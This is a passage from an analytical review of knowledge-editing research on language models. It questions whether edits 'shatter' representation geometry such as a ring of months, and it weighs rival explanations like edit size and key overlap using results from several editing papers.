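| Structure of the knowledge | Known, because the authors built it | Inferred from plots |
| Accuracy measured on | Facts from the three cyclic orders | A broad exam with few calendar questions |

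In the synthetic model, changing one fact about one entity disturbed the representations of thousands of others. In Llama 3, every month was the starting month in three edits and the new answer in three more, so the edits targeted the whole ring. The distorted ring therefore can't show that damage spreads to things the edits didn't target, which is part of what "shattering" means. In the month test, only the lower exam scores can show that. The city test is better evidence of spread, because the authors edited only Paris and the representations of the other cities moved too.

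The exam scores have a different weakness, because a broken ring of months can't itself cause wrong answers about law or biology. In the synthetic model, every fact depended on one of the rings. If Llama 3 got worse at law, the edits must have disturbed something besides the months, and the broken ring is at most a sign of this wider disturbance. In Llama 3, Nishi and colleagues examined only the representations of the months.

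The closest synthetic counterpart to the exam is the cyclic order that the edit didn't involve, which degraded about as much as the edited one. But all three orders arrange the same 2,048 entities, so this order is more closely related to the edit than law is to the calendar.

The tests also differed in their number of trials. With 25 edits at each distance, Nishi and coauthors could see how much the damage varied between edits. They ran only one sequence of edits on Llama 3, and a different sequence might have given different scores.

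### A shift that could leave the ring intact

Shifting the meanings of "eight", "nine" and "ten" by the same amount would satisfy all 36 month edits and leave the ring intact. The model could instead treat each starting month as the month $d$ places earlier for an edit distance of $d$. At distance 1, treating January as December gives August, September and October, the three answers the edits require. Both solutions are inferences from the published design, and Nishi and coauthors didn't test either.

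MEMIT may be unable to shift the number words. Nishi and colleagues don't specify the subject of each edit, but if it is the month, the keys come from the months and not from the offsets. The three January edits then have almost the same key but different targets.

In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) studied this kind of conflict in several models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used MEMIT to insert 100 false facts in a single batch. In Llama 3, 99% of the edits succeeded when each fact was about a different subject, but only 38% did when all the facts were about "John Smith".

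MEMIT's formula shows why. Suppose a batch contains $n$ edits with the same key $k$, and let $s = k^\top C^{-1}k$, as before. The layer's output for that key moves towards the average of the $n$ targets, covering this fraction of the distance:

$$\frac{ns}{1+ns}$$

With $s = 4$ and three edits, the output moves 92% of the way to the average. An average of "plays basketball" and "comes from England" probably won't produce either answer. The January edits have a better compromise, since reading January as an earlier month satisfies all three. But MEMIT searches for each target separately, so it may find one value that favours "August" regardless of the offset and another that favours "September". Dong and colleagues modified MEMIT to search for a single value that works for every edit with the same subject, which raised the success rate on "John Smith" in Llama 3 to 71%. This version might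 be more likely to find the uniform shift on the month edits.

These conflicts don't necessarily make the damage worse. In the same Llama 3 test, Dong and colleagues found that unrelated facts survived better when the edits shared a subject (98%, against 82% with different subjects). They attribute this to the low success rate of the edits that shared a subject, since failed edits change the model less. Shared keys might therefore have reduced the damage in the month test, at least where edits to the same month fell in the same batch. Nishi and colleagues don't report how many of their 36 edits succeeded, or whether the success rate was the same at all three distances.

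### Larger edits as a rival explanation

The main alternative explanation to shattering in both tests is that more distant answers may need larger weight changes, which distort the ring and harm the model without the distortion causing the harm.

Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge in Superposition*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, derived a formula that makes this explanation more precise. After $n$ ROME-style edits to one layer, the layer's output for some other fact $j$ has changed by

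$$\Delta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i,k_j)\,\delta_i, \qquad p(k_i,k_j) = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_i}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change that edit $i$ makes to its own output, and $p$ measures how much the keys of the two facts overlap. The formula doesn't refer to a ring or any other manifold. The month test used the same 36 prompts at every distance, so their overlap with any given legal fact should have been nearly the same. If $\delta_i$ was larger at distance 3 than at distance 1, the edits at distance 3 would have disturbed both the months and the legal facts more. MEMIT's formula differs in detail but has the same general form.

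Hu and colleagues measured $p$ among 128 facts in eleven models, including Llama 3 8B. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large. In the first layer of four models, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had an overlap above 0.95, so an edit to one man's native language in that layer would also affect the other's. Within a model family, larger models had less overlap.

This could explain why the synthetic model collapsed while Llama 3 declined gradually. As a rough guide, keys that point in random directions in $D$ dimensions typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{D}$. The synthetic model's keys have 96 dimensions if Nishi and coauthors kept the standard MLP width of the code they adapted, which gives an overlap of about 0.10. Llama 3 8B's keys have 14,336 dimensions, which gives about 0.008. Real keys aren't random, as the two Vladimirs show, but the difference in scale is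 large. Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails, but they measured overlap, not how much general ability edited models lose.

In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether larger changes do more damage. They trained six models with the GPT-2 design on artificial facts that linked 200 entities in random networks. They used ROME to change individual facts and compared how far each edit moved the subject's representation with how much accuracy the model lost.

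Larger movements were associated with larger losses in five of the six models. The rank correlations were about 0.3 for the three models trained on a network with evenly spread links, and 0.64 and 0.71 for two of the models trained on a network in which a few entities have most of the links. The sixth model, the deepest one trained on the second network, showed no correlation. None of these facts were arranged in a ring, so the results moderately support the rival explanation. They don't show that the size of the movement is the only factor, because in the second network the number of links a subject had predicted damage better (0.82 to 0.94).

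Takahashi and colleagues also found a very different pattern of damage from the one in the synthetic rings. After an edit, their models still gave the right answer for only 17% to 57% of the other facts about the same subject, but for over 99% of the facts with the same relation and a different subject. ROME therefore doesn't always cause the near-total collapse that Nishi and colleagues saw, even in models trained on artificial facts.

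In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) found broad damage where there was no manifold to break. They trained a model with 31 million parameters on 120,000 artificial subjects, each with six randomly assigned attributes. They then fine-tuned it to give the same value of one attribute for every subject. As they point out, the model could have kept its stored facts and learned to give that answer whenever a question concerned that attribute. Instead, accuracy on the rest of its knowledge fell from about 95% to between 70% and 80%.

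This resembles the month test, where a simple uniform shift would also have been enough. But fine-tuning differs from MEMIT, and smaller edits did much less harm. When Iofinova and Alistarh used a restricted form of fine-tuning to change one fact, or ten facts in the same way, most other facts stayed intact.

### Do the synthetic experiments rule this out?

Nishi and colleagues' best reply is that they varied the distance directly in the synthetic model, where they could take one fact and change only the new answer. They argue that this "approximates an intervention on representation geometry itself". But a more distant answer could change both the geometry and the size of the edit, so this doesn't separate the two.

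The way Nishi and coauthors searched for new values makes it plausible that their edits differed in size. For ROME, the search stopped once the model gave the new answer, which could take from 5 to 500 steps. With their settings, the optimiser moves each number in the value by roughly 0.001 per step, so 5 steps would move each number by about 0.005 and 500 steps could move it by up to 0.5. If the neighbouring entity is already a likely second choice for the model, a distance-1 edit would take only a few steps, which could explain why such edits did almost no harm. Nishi and coauthors report neither the number of steps nor the size of the weight changes, and they made no control edits of equal size in the synthetic model or in Llama 3.

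The mismatch between MEMIT's R and its loss of recall at distance 4 is also larger on the order that played no part in the edit, and AlphaEdit shows the same pattern there:

| | R, distance 3 | R, distance 4 | Fall in recall, distance 3 (points) | Fall in recall, distance 4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 8.35 | 7.70 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 7.60 | 6.99 | 59.6 | 66.1 |

With both methods, the representations were less distorted at distance 4, but the model lost about six more points of recall. These differences are small compared with the jump between distances 1 and 2, but they suggest that R doesn't measure everything that harms the model.

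A change in geometry isn't always harmful. Representations change whenever the prompt changes, even though the weights stay the same. For example, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim found that irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the weekdays slightly around their circle, a change nobody would consider harmful. A change does harm only if later layers can't use the new arrangement, and R doesn't measure whether they can.

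### Are months typical of what people edit?

The month test may also overstate the harm from ordinary edits. Months are connected to birthdays, holidays, seasons and much else, and Takahashi and colleagues found that editing highly connected subjects did the most damage in the network that better resembles real knowledge.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in pretrained models. In *KnowledgeSmith*, they used AlphaEdit on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. They edited facts at different levels of a hierarchy, from broad questions such as what the DNA double helix is to details such as the year of its discovery. Edits sometimes altered related facts by mistake, especially edits at the higher levels. Correcting one person's employer may therefore be much safer than changing the answers to 36 questions about the calendar.

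Luo and colleagues also found that editing made models less reliable outside the subject area of the edits. Their edits concerned economics, physics, history and biology, where much of the knowledge has no obvious cyclic order. If shattering is the general explanation for such losses, it must also apply to this kind of knowledge, and the evidence from months of the year can't establish that it does.
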